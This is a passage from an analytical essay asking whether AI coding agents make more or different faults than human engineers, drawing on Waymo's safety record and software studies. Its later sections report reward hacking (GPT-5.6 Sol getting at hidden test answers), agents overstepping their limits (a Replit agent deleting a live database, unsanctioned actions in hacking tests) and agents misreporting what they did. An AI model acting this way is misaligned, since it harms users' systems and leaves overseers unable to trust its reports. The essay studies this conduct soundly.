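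The record is weaker on repeated, avoidable mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, says the state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including one by three cars. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that Waymo suspended its freeway service everywhere. Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed either problem, because it leaves out freeways and doesn't count cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

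### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Positive risk balance would in principle allow a car that is barely safer than a human driver, but the public seems to want a much safer one. According to Koopman and Widen, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* by Liu, Yang and Xu found that a car four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and about nineteen times fewer serious ones. By that measure they have passed the lower threshold but are well short of the higher one, though a comparison based on deaths might give a different result.

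Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, thinks such demands rest on a double standard. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA's statement on the IIHS study, he complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey in which most people were still afraid of self-driving technology. He doubts better statistics will reassure them, because they are reacting to particular things the cars have done.

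Many people ride in the cars anyway. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. Zipper notes that many San Franciscans pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver. But passengers are the people least afraid of the cars, and unlike a cyclist in the next lane, they can opt out at any time.

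## Does AI-written code have more faults than human-written code?

Waymo and its critics could argue about the human crash rate because the police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Nobody keeps comparable records for software. Firms seldom publish the faults in their code and don't all count them the same way, so the evidence on human programmers comes mostly from handbooks, consultants and surveys, and some of it is decades old.

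### How many faults do engineers make?

A common measure is fault density, the number of faults per thousand lines of code. In the programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004), Steve McConnell put the industry average at 1 to 25 faults per thousand lines for released software. He also reported that testers in one division of Microsoft found 10 to 20 faults per thousand lines before release, and that about 0.5 remained afterwards. The Microsoft figures date from 1992, but they show how much checks before release matter. If the code had 15 faults per thousand lines when testing began, the checks removed about 97% of them.

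Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software projects for decades, estimated that formal inspection, in which several colleagues read the code together by a fixed procedure, catches about 60–65% of the faults. He estimated that most kinds of testing catch only about 30% each. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults. An inspection that catches 60 leaves 40, and three rounds of testing reduce that to 28, then 20, then 14. Without the inspection, the same three rounds leave 34. So if nobody inspects the agents' code, it would have to start with about 60% fewer faults than engineers' inspected code to end up with the same number.

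That calculation is rough. It assumes that each round catches the same share of the remaining faults, but successive checks often miss the same faults. Ordinary code review is also less thorough than a formal inspection, so skipping it probably leaves fewer extra faults in the code than skipping an inspection would.

DORA, a research programme at Google, measures the share of a team's releases that cause a failure the team must fix or roll back immediately. In its 2024 survey, the best-performing group of teams estimated their share at about 5% and the worst at about 40%. These figures aren't fault rates per change, because one release may contain many changes. If each release contains ten changes and 5% of releases fail, about 0.5% of changes cause a failure.

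The worst teams in DORA's survey fail eight times as often as the best. That gap is wider than the overall gap between people and AI in any study below, so the comparison depends heavily on which people AI is measured against.

### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for users in at least 74 countries. Some people on social media blamed AI. Microsoft denied this the next day in a post on X, calling the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *'Recovery Is Underway'*, 2026).

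Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of its workplace software, gave a fuller account on 16 November, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage*. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to email and other services. The fix contained a fault that could make a server freeze under certain loads. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks, saw no problems, and ran it worldwide for more than three months. Its load tests did not reveal the fault either. According to Lamanna in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft had tended to test on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores.

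On the day of the outage, Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic onto these gateways while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers froze, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, and many of those froze too. A separate mechanism that should have contained the failure didn't work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America had stopped responding. Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*, which draws on internal memos that Reuters saw, reports that Lamanna told colleagues the component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

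Microsoft's denial concerns only what caused the outage. It would be true even if an engineer had used an AI assistant to write the July fix, so it doesn't establish that the fault was human error. Such use is quite possible, since AI reportedly wrote about 30% of the company's code in 2025. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft's later post-incident report ruled out the use of AI tools. Taken literally, this would exclude an AI assistant too, but it is a newspaper's paraphrase. Microsoft also sells AI agents and has a reason to clear them of blame.

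A day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flight departures across the United States because its communications network had become unreliable. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The FAA's early findings suggested that excessive traffic had overwhelmed old telecommunications equipment. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two suspected sites, but investigators had not yet established the root cause.

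AI may still have played an indirect part in that month's failures. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that most of the affected organisations had an upgrade go wrong. AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people did, and each flaw needs a patch. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Any patch can introduce a fault, whether a person or an AI writes it. But nobody has shown that the increase in patches caused any particular outage.

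The outage shows a problem with measuring fault rates, though one outage doesn't establish the rate for people or for AI. The July fix passed its tests and its staged release, and a researcher who checked on it after one month, or even three, would have recorded it as a success.

### The same function, written by people and by models

The largest comparison of human and AI code spans two papers by the same group of researchers, based mainly in Naples. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) analysed more than 500,000 samples in the programming languages Python and Java. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the work to C, a language common in operating systems. The second paper reuses the first one's Python and Java data, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

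The researchers started with human-written functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from open-source projects. Three AI models each wrote a new version of every function, using only the programmer's short description and the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs. This produced 787,562 functions in four versions, one human and three by AI. The researchers then ran static analysers, programs that flag suspicious patterns in code without running it. Semgrep looked for vulnerabilities, and the other analysers looked for faults in general.

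| Share of functions with at least one warning | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, any fault | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java, any fault | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, any fault | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, vulnerability | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, vulnerability | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, vulnerability | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

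Neither AI-written nor human-written code clearly has more faults overall. In counts by Improta and colleagues, averaged over the three models, AI-written code had 16% fewer warnings in total than human-written code in Python, 13% fewer in Java and 5% more in C. They write in a summary that AI produces substantially more defects than people in Python and Java, but these counts don't support that.

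Counting warnings per line instead of per function reverses the first two results. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so they had roughly 1.6 times as many warnings per line in Python and Java and 2.4 times as many in C. Counting per function is fairer if a short function does the same job as a long one. But the researchers think the models' functions are often short because they leave out work, such as handling errors and unusual inputs. A missing check can be a serious fault, and a static analyser may not detect it.

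A warning is also not the same as a fault. The human Python code had about 118 warnings per thousand lines, nearly five times the top of McConnell's range for faults in released software. Almost half of those warnings came from a single rule against using parts of another component that its author has marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose. If the rule is excluded from both counts, the models' code has about 40% more warnings than the human code, instead of 16% fewer.

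The most common warning about the models' Python code was for a function input that is never used. If that rule is also left out, people and models are almost exactly level. Some of these warnings matter. For example, a function that receives the time of an order but ignores it can't be enforcing a thirty-minute limit on cancellations. In other cases, the model may not have needed an input that the researchers' instructions required the function to accept.

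The security results are less favourable to the models. On average, 7.3% of their Python functions triggered a vulnerability warning, compared with 5.6% of the human ones. In Java the figures were 11.3% and 3.0%. DeepSeek accounts for much of the Java gap, and 62% of its warnings there concerned sensitive information in logs or leftover debugging code. But the other two models' warning rates were also at least twice the human rate. In Python, the OpenAI model's code triggered 13,419 warnings for dangerous faults that might let an attacker run commands on the machine, compared with 2,243 for human code.

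In C the models did slightly better than people on average, at 8.4% against 8.9%, largely because Qwen's figure was so low. Part of Qwen's advantage is an artefact, because about 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, and Semgrep can't find a vulnerability in code it can't parse. Still, all three models triggered fewer warnings than people for the classic C mistake of writing past the end of a block of memory.

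The human programmers also had advantages that the models lacked. Their functions came from published projects, so they could test and correct them, and colleagues may have reviewed them. The models got a description that averaged 25 to 40 words or symbols and had to answer without seeing the surrounding code, running anything or trying again. A coding agent normally does all three. The study therefore comes closer to comparing published human code with a model's first draft than to comparing two finished products. The researchers also didn't run the code, so they couldn't tell whether any version did what its description asked for.

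The models are old as well. The OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5-turbo, which powered early versions of ChatGPT. For C it was gpt-oss-20B, a newer but small model that anyone can download. The researchers also had gpt-oss-20B write 1,000 of the Python functions and 1,000 of the Java ones. It produced fewer vulnerable functions than GPT-3.5-turbo in both languages, but its Python code triggered more fault warnings.

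The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger Anthropic model that has since been superseded, on 600 tasks. Its code triggered fault warnings on about two thirds of them and security warnings on about one third. The tasks came from a set that the researchers had assembled because it was especially prone to such problems. The result shows that a recent model still writes code that analysers flag, but it doesn't show whether engineers would have done better on the same tasks.

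An older, much-quoted figure has the same weakness. Cotroneo and colleagues describe a study by Pearce and others in which about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot wrote for 89 scenarios was vulnerable. Pearce's team had picked scenarios where a security mistake was likely, and had no human-written code to compare with Copilot's.

### Real changes in real projects

Other researchers have studied code changes that people submitted to working projects. This avoids artificial tasks but makes it harder to tell which code an AI wrote.

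CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects on GitHub. The 320 that AI had helped to write averaged 10.83 issues each, and the 150 that the company classed as human averaged 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, and formatting problems were 2.66 times as common. These may annoy the next engineer without affecting users. But logic errors were also 75% more common, and critical and major issues were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common, so the gap isn't limited to readability and formatting.

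CodeRabbit sells automated code review and used its own categories to count issues. It found an average of more than six issues per human pull request, which suggests a low threshold for counting something as an issue. It also counted issues per pull request, so if the AI pull requests were 68% longer than the human ones, both groups would have had the same number of issues per line.

The labels are uncertain too. CodeRabbit looked for signs that AI had contributed to a change and assumed that people had written all the other changes unaided. Suppose a fifth of the "human" changes had undisclosed AI help and were as faulty as the AI group. The changes written without AI would then average about 5.4 issues, and the ratio would be 2 instead of 1.7. But people who leave visible traces of an AI tool may be less careful than those who remove them, which would exaggerate the gap.

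A study inside a single company can avoid some of these problems. In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed the internal records of a large Chinese car maker that had adopted a Copilot-like assistant. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much results change for people who adopt a tool and for people who don't over the same period. This helps to separate the tool's effect from other changes at the firm. They found no statistically significant fall in faults relative to the amount of code, but the faults that did occur were more severe.

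Accepting the assistant's code completions was associated with fewer faults, while asking it questions in a chat window was associated with more. Zhang and colleagues can't easily rule out that programmers turn to the chat window when a problem is already hard, which may explain some of the extra faults. The faults were more severe with both uses, which makes the finding on severity more worrying. But an assistant that answers questions is very different from an agent that writes and tests a whole change.

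*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examined the work of 802 developers. Their output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, while the share of changes that reviewers merged and the share that engineers later undid stayed about the same. This is the most encouraging result for those who favour delegating more work to AI, since the rate of visible failure didn't rise with output.

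If the number of changes grew in line with output, though, the number of reverts also roughly doubled. Counting reverts also misses hidden faults. Microsoft's July fix, for example, would have passed this test for months. And because people were reviewing the changes, the result applies to agents and reviewers working together and can't show what would happen without review.

Research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that tests alone are a poor substitute for reviewers' judgement. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, to judge AI-written changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' rejection of some human-written changes that their projects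 had accepted. Some of the AI changes broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem, and others fell short of the project's standards. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' objections.

Improta and colleagues cite a large study of AI-written changes in real projects, which found that a substantial fraction of the problems those changes introduced were never fixed. Engineers also leave many of their own faults unfixed, so this finding doesn't establish a difference between AI-written and human-written code.

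Surveys provide weaker evidence still. Software vendors such as New Relic ask executives whether AI has made their code more or less reliable, which measures what executives believe. DORA estimated in 2024 that teams with more AI adoption had less stable releases, but this was also based on respondents' accounts of their own teams. CodeRabbit cites a report in which pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5%, which together would mean about 48% more incidents per author. But many other things can change in a year, and the figures don't separate AI-written changes from the rest.

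### Why the results differ

Some of the studies seem to contradict each other only because they count at different stages. CodeRabbit counted problems in changes as people submitted them, while He and colleagues counted changes that engineers undid after merging. Suppose human-written changes contain 100 faults and reviewers catch 75. If the same number of AI changes contains 168 faults, as CodeRabbit's ratio implies, reviewers would have to catch 143, or about 85%, to leave the same 25. That is hard but possible, especially if they know an agent wrote the code and read it more suspiciously. CodeRabbit's AI changes could then be worse than human ones when submitted but no worse after release, though reviewers would have to do more work.

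The choice of tasks matters as much as the stage. Engineers tend to give agents the jobs they expect them to do well, which makes agents look better in any comparison of real changes. In the Naples experiments every author had the same tasks, but neither engineers nor agents worked in their normal surroundings. LinearB found that even the best organisations merge a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's. This is also hard to interpret, since a team may abandon an agent's change because it is faulty or because it took so little effort to produce that nobody minded discarding it.

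New models come out faster than researchers can study them, which adds to the confusion. Researchers need months to collect code changes and even longer to see which ones cause trouble, and by then programmers have usually moved on to another model. Shorter studies would miss faults like Microsoft's, which took more than three months to appear.

### The evidence on current models

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
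|---|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues, extended by Improta and colleagues | The same functions by people and three models | Mixed on faults; more vulnerability warnings for AI in Python and Java, slightly fewer in C | Old models, first drafts, warnings instead of confirmed faults |
| Improta and colleagues, further test | Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 difficult tasks | Fault warnings on about two thirds, security warnings on about one third | No human result on the same tasks |
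| CodeRabbit | 320 AI-assisted and 150 apparently human pull requests | 10.83 issues each against 6.45 | Uncertain authorship; the seller of a review tool did the counting |
| Zhang and colleagues | A car maker's code with and without an AI assistant | No significant fall in fault density; more severe faults | One firm, and an assistant instead of an agent |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers, against their earlier output | Output 2.09 times as high; merge and revert rates flat | People still reviewed the changes; reverts miss hidden faults |
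| METR | Maintainers' verdicts on AI changes that had passed tests | About half not fit to merge | Agents from 2024 and 2025, without a chance to revise |

None of these studies compares a current model with engineers on the same tasks, with the same checks, and then tracks later failures. The older results probably overstate the faults in code from today's agents, which can run and correct their code before anyone else sees it, but by how much is unknown. The Opus 4.8 test is a reason not to assume that the security problems have gone away.

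CodeRabbit's ratio therefore can't be quoted as the fault rate of AI-written code in late 2026. No published study yet shows that current agents make fewer faults than competent engineers, so a firm that wants to stop reading its agents' code has no such comparison to rely on. The best evidence from real work, from He and colleagues, supports the more limited claim that while people kept reviewing, developers produced about twice as much and had to undo about the same share of it.

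## Do AI systems make different mistakes from people?

An engineer and a coding agent with the same fault rate pose the same risk only if their faults are equally easy to catch, equally harmful and equally likely to be repeated across many firms. Suppose each introduces a fault in 4 of every 100 changes. If a reviewer catches three of the engineer's four faults but only two of the agent's, twice as many of the agent's faults reach users. The agent would also be riskier if it made the same mistake at hundreds of firms, or if one of its mistakes could wipe out a database.

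Gavran uses the driving test to illustrate the problem. An examiner watches a learner for about an hour and then lets them drive anywhere, because people are predictable enough for a short test to be informative. Current AI systems would easily pass the same test, but few people would take that as proof that they can handle situations missing from their training data. His demand for stronger evidence from coding agents likewise assumes that their mistakes are less predictable than people's. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that, since models learn from human code, including its mistakes, and their bugs are often of the same kinds that people commonly write.

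### Errors that look right

A language model learns to write code by predicting how existing code continues. This makes it good at producing features of well-written code, such as sensible names and helpful comments, which it can do even when the logic is wrong. Confused or hurried engineers often leave signs of trouble, such as vague names or half-finished comments, and reviewers use them to decide where to read closely. A model's code may contain fewer of these signs.

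Some faults are also hard to spot by reading the code, whoever wrote it. They may involve unusual inputs, requirements that nobody wrote down, or concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. Suppose the shop's cancellation code checks that the warehouse hasn't packed the parcel and then issues a refund. Each line looks right, but if a worker packs the parcel between the check and the refund, the customer gets both the money and the goods.

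Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post by an engineer at a security firm, describes a convincing error by Claude. The engineer had written a tool that detects copied code, and it crashed for one user. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and submitted a rewrite with a detailed explanation. The engineer found the explanation plausible despite having written the function. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The original function was correct, and the crash came from two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, which Macs normally treat as the same name.

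The tool's tests failed on Claude's rewrite, so a routine check caught the problem that the explanation had obscured. Another example in the post is weaker. Three leading models translated a small C function, which adds one to a number, into Python, and none pointed out that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. Many human programmers would probably write the same translation, and it is correct for every input on which the C function has a defined result.

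*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* is a summary by researchers who examined 2,315 pieces of code that ChatGPT had written for real developers. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files and judged the code about as likely to be vulnerable as code written by developers. But they warn that models can produce polished code and clear explanations even when the answer is wrong, which is riskier for inexperienced developers. Models also raised convincing false alarms, such as reporting several kinds of vulnerability in a harmless line that wrote a message to a log.

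People write faults that look right too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, on Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with student programmers, describes a program with one wrong letter in a list of coordinates. The program passed 200 tests, and the wrong letter then made it fail on only 1,297 of a million inputs. CodeRabbit also found more readability problems in AI-assisted changes than in human ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents' code always looks clean. The argument needs evidence that reviewers miss a larger share of agents' faults than of engineers' faults. These examples make that plausible but don't measure it.

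### Passing the test without doing the job

Developers train coding models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding attempts that score well, for example by passing automatic tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A useless function that always returns "true" passes every test whose correct answer is "true". If a shortcut passes the same tests as a real solution, training reinforces both.

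METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

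The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those runs:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although both come from the same runs. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

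A firm has the same problem if it counts every change that passes its tests as good. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes and 960 pass, but 30 of those pass only because of a shortcut. The firm would record a fault rate of 4% when the true rate is at least 7%. Further training on similar tests could reduce the recorded rate without improving the code.

Engineers also game targets. Someone whose bonus depends on closing bug reports can close them without fixing the bugs, and Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. So a firm can still compare agents with engineers fairly despite reward hacking, if it judges both by results that neither could aim at directly, such as failures in later use. Comparing their test scores is less fair if the agents learned from similar tests and the engineers didn't.

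Even a falling rate of cheating can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less often, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

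### The same mistake in many places

When one model writes code for thousands of firms, it can make the same mistake at all of them. Waymo's cars stopped together during San Francisco's power cut because they ran the same driving software. Faulty programs may fail at different times, but an attacker who learns to exploit a vulnerability at one firm can look for the same one at others.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they can make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another,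 covering 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who get a question wrong probably choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, too. The questions also didn't involve writing code.

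Two experiments allow a comparison between the coding mistakes of people and those of AI systems. Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make mistakes independently. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by running several versions of a program and accepting the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote the same program for a simulated anti-missile system, without discussing it with each other. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models, making 69 attempts across three programming languages. Both teams ran the programs that passed 200 tests on a million random inputs.

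| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Working separately didn't keep students or agents from making some of the same mistakes. About half of the faults in the students' programs appeared in more than one program, and two inputs each made eight of the 27 programs fail. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists several causes that earlier researchers identified, including interpreting an ambiguous specification the same way and choosing similar designs. Knight and Leveson had used a carefully corrected specification, and they attributed some of the shared faults to gaps in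 the students' knowledge of geometry.

The students failed together about ten times as often as chance predicts, and the agents about four times as often. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the agents' errors were less correlated, because one very poor agent program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the Pascal programs, which didn't include that program, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, while chance predicts about 3.

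Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents' programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees. By contrast, two students who overlooked the same case in another part of the problem wrote programs that failed 231 times and 37 times.

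The agents' average failure rate was 45% lower than the students', so the better programmers may also have made the more uniform mistakes. But The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates, so the students' inexperience may explain the gap. The specification has also been public for decades, and discussions of it may have been in the models' training data. A single geometry problem is also weak evidence about ordinary business software.

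*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* finds that different models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three agents' programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one per million. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired programs by 14 models with each other and with old human-written ones, and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair failed. Pairing could improve reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources, but the gain depended on the language and the task. They conclude that AI-written programs add new variety but do not remove the old problem of correlated failures.

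Software had shared weaknesses before AI wrote any of it. A single fault in Microsoft's gateway software disrupted email in at least 74 countries. But Microsoft could identify the component and repair it, so its customers didn't have to search their own code. If a model writes the same vulnerability into the code of a thousand firms, it may look different each time, and there may be no common component to replace.

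### Acting beyond the task

An AI agent can do harm without writing any faulty code. If a firm gives it access to live systems, its commands can take effect before anyone reviews them. The possible damage then depends on what the agent can access, even if its task is trivial.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software founders, reported on X that an agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised.

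Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute has recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests of their hacking ability. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests asked models to carry out attacks, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent oversteps during ordinary programming. Calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs.

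In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. A user who relies on the agent's own report may not discover an unauthorised action until something breaks.

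This behaviour may partly be a side effect of making agents more useful, because a persistent agent will sometimes treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

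Behaviour also does not necessarily improve with each release, so a firm that has watched one version behave well for six months still has to test the next. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 then fell short of OpenAI's standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 followed in November.

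People also delete the wrong database, and some knowingly exceed their authority. Firms already limit the damage by restricting what each employee can access, and they can do the same for an agent. There seem to be no comparable figures for how often engineers and agents with the same access overstep, so it isn't clear that agents do so more often.

### What is easier with a model than with a person

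Models have some advantages over human engineers. They don't tire, so an agent repairing a payment system at three in the morning won't make mistakes from lack of sleep. A firm can also give a model the same task a hundred times and count the failures. The same test wouldn't work on an engineer, who would remember the earlier attempts.

Developers can test an AI model more thoroughly before release than an employer can test a new engineer before the first day of work, and repeated testing can reveal improvement quickly. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* found that models detected and repaired about half of the vulnerabilities in October 2024, and that newer models managed 75–80% in September 2025. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 because internal tests had shown the problem before customers met it.

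Trail of Bits notes that the same request can produce different code each time, so one good run proves little, and that updating a model can change its behaviour. A hundred runs give a better estimate, but only for the version tested and for tasks like those in the test.

A model's mistakes can spread across the thousands of firms that use it, but its developer can also correct a weakness once and send the improved version to every customer. A firm, by contrast, has to retrain its engineers one by one. Updating the model doesn't repair the code that the old version wrote, however. If that version wrote vulnerable login pages for six months, somebody still has to find and fix them.

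### What an average error rate hides

How much an average fault rate hides depends partly on what a firm counts. If it counts only the faults that reviewers find, an agent will look better than it is when its errors are convincing enough for reviewers to miss. Counting the missed faults as well corrects this, but only once somebody discovers them. Reward hacking distorts the average when the firm measures faults with the same tests that the agent was trying to pass, and matters less when it counts failures in use.

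A fault in one AI model could cause many firms' software to fail at once. Counting errors more accurately doesn't reveal this risk, just as an average crash rate doesn't reveal that a whole fleet of cars could stall at once. If a thousand firms fail on the same afternoon, there may not be enough engineers to help them all. Judging the risk also requires knowing how many firms depend on the same model and how much damage a shared fault could do.

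A fault rate per change doesn't count actions beyond the task, because an agent can delete a database without submitting a change. A firm has to record these actions separately and compare their number with the time its agents have spent with access to live systems. The worst ones may still be so rare that a clean record proves little until it covers a long period, as with deaths in Waymo's cars.

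## Can the test used for cars be applied to code?

Waymo's safety record comes from dividing crashes by miles and comparing the result with the same figure for people. For coding agents, the equivalent would be to divide incidents by changes and compare that with the engineers' rate. A fair comparison needs a unit that measures how much work each side did, a human baseline for similar work, and a rule that makes companies report failures. The task and the system should also stay much the same during the test, and any harm should show up before the test ends. Driving comes much closer to meeting these conditions than code does:

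| | Driving | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A mile | A change, from one word to thousands of lines |
| Human baseline | Police records and government mileage estimates | Few records, and engineers now use AI too |
| Reporting | Companies must report driverless crashes | Firms mostly choose what to disclose |
| Task | Similar from month to month | Shifts as firms trust agents with harder work |
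| System | Regular software updates | Regular updates, and often an entirely new model |
| Harm | Usually visible at once | Can stay hidden for months |

### What makes code harder to measure

A firm can make its coding agent look safer by splitting the same work into smaller changes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and 20 of them cause incidents, a rate of 2%. If the agent splits each change in two, the same 20 incidents produce a rate of 1%. A car company can't do this with crashes per mile because a mile is a fixed distance, although a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

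Counting changes also doesn't account for how many people use the code. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the right measure depends on what the system does. Failures per hour suit a system that continuously controls a dangerous process, failures per demand suit an emergency shutdown system, and time out of service suits airline reservations. The online shop could count wrong refunds per million orders. That would be useful to the shop, but researchers couldn't add its figures to a bank's the way they can add miles driven in Phoenix to miles driven in Austin.

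The human baseline also changes over time. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. Engineers' tools are changing much faster than vehicles did. Where AI already writes most of the code, engineers write few changes without it, and older records cover different tools and often different people. The realistic baseline is now an engineer who uses AI and checks the result, so the comparison is between more and less human control.

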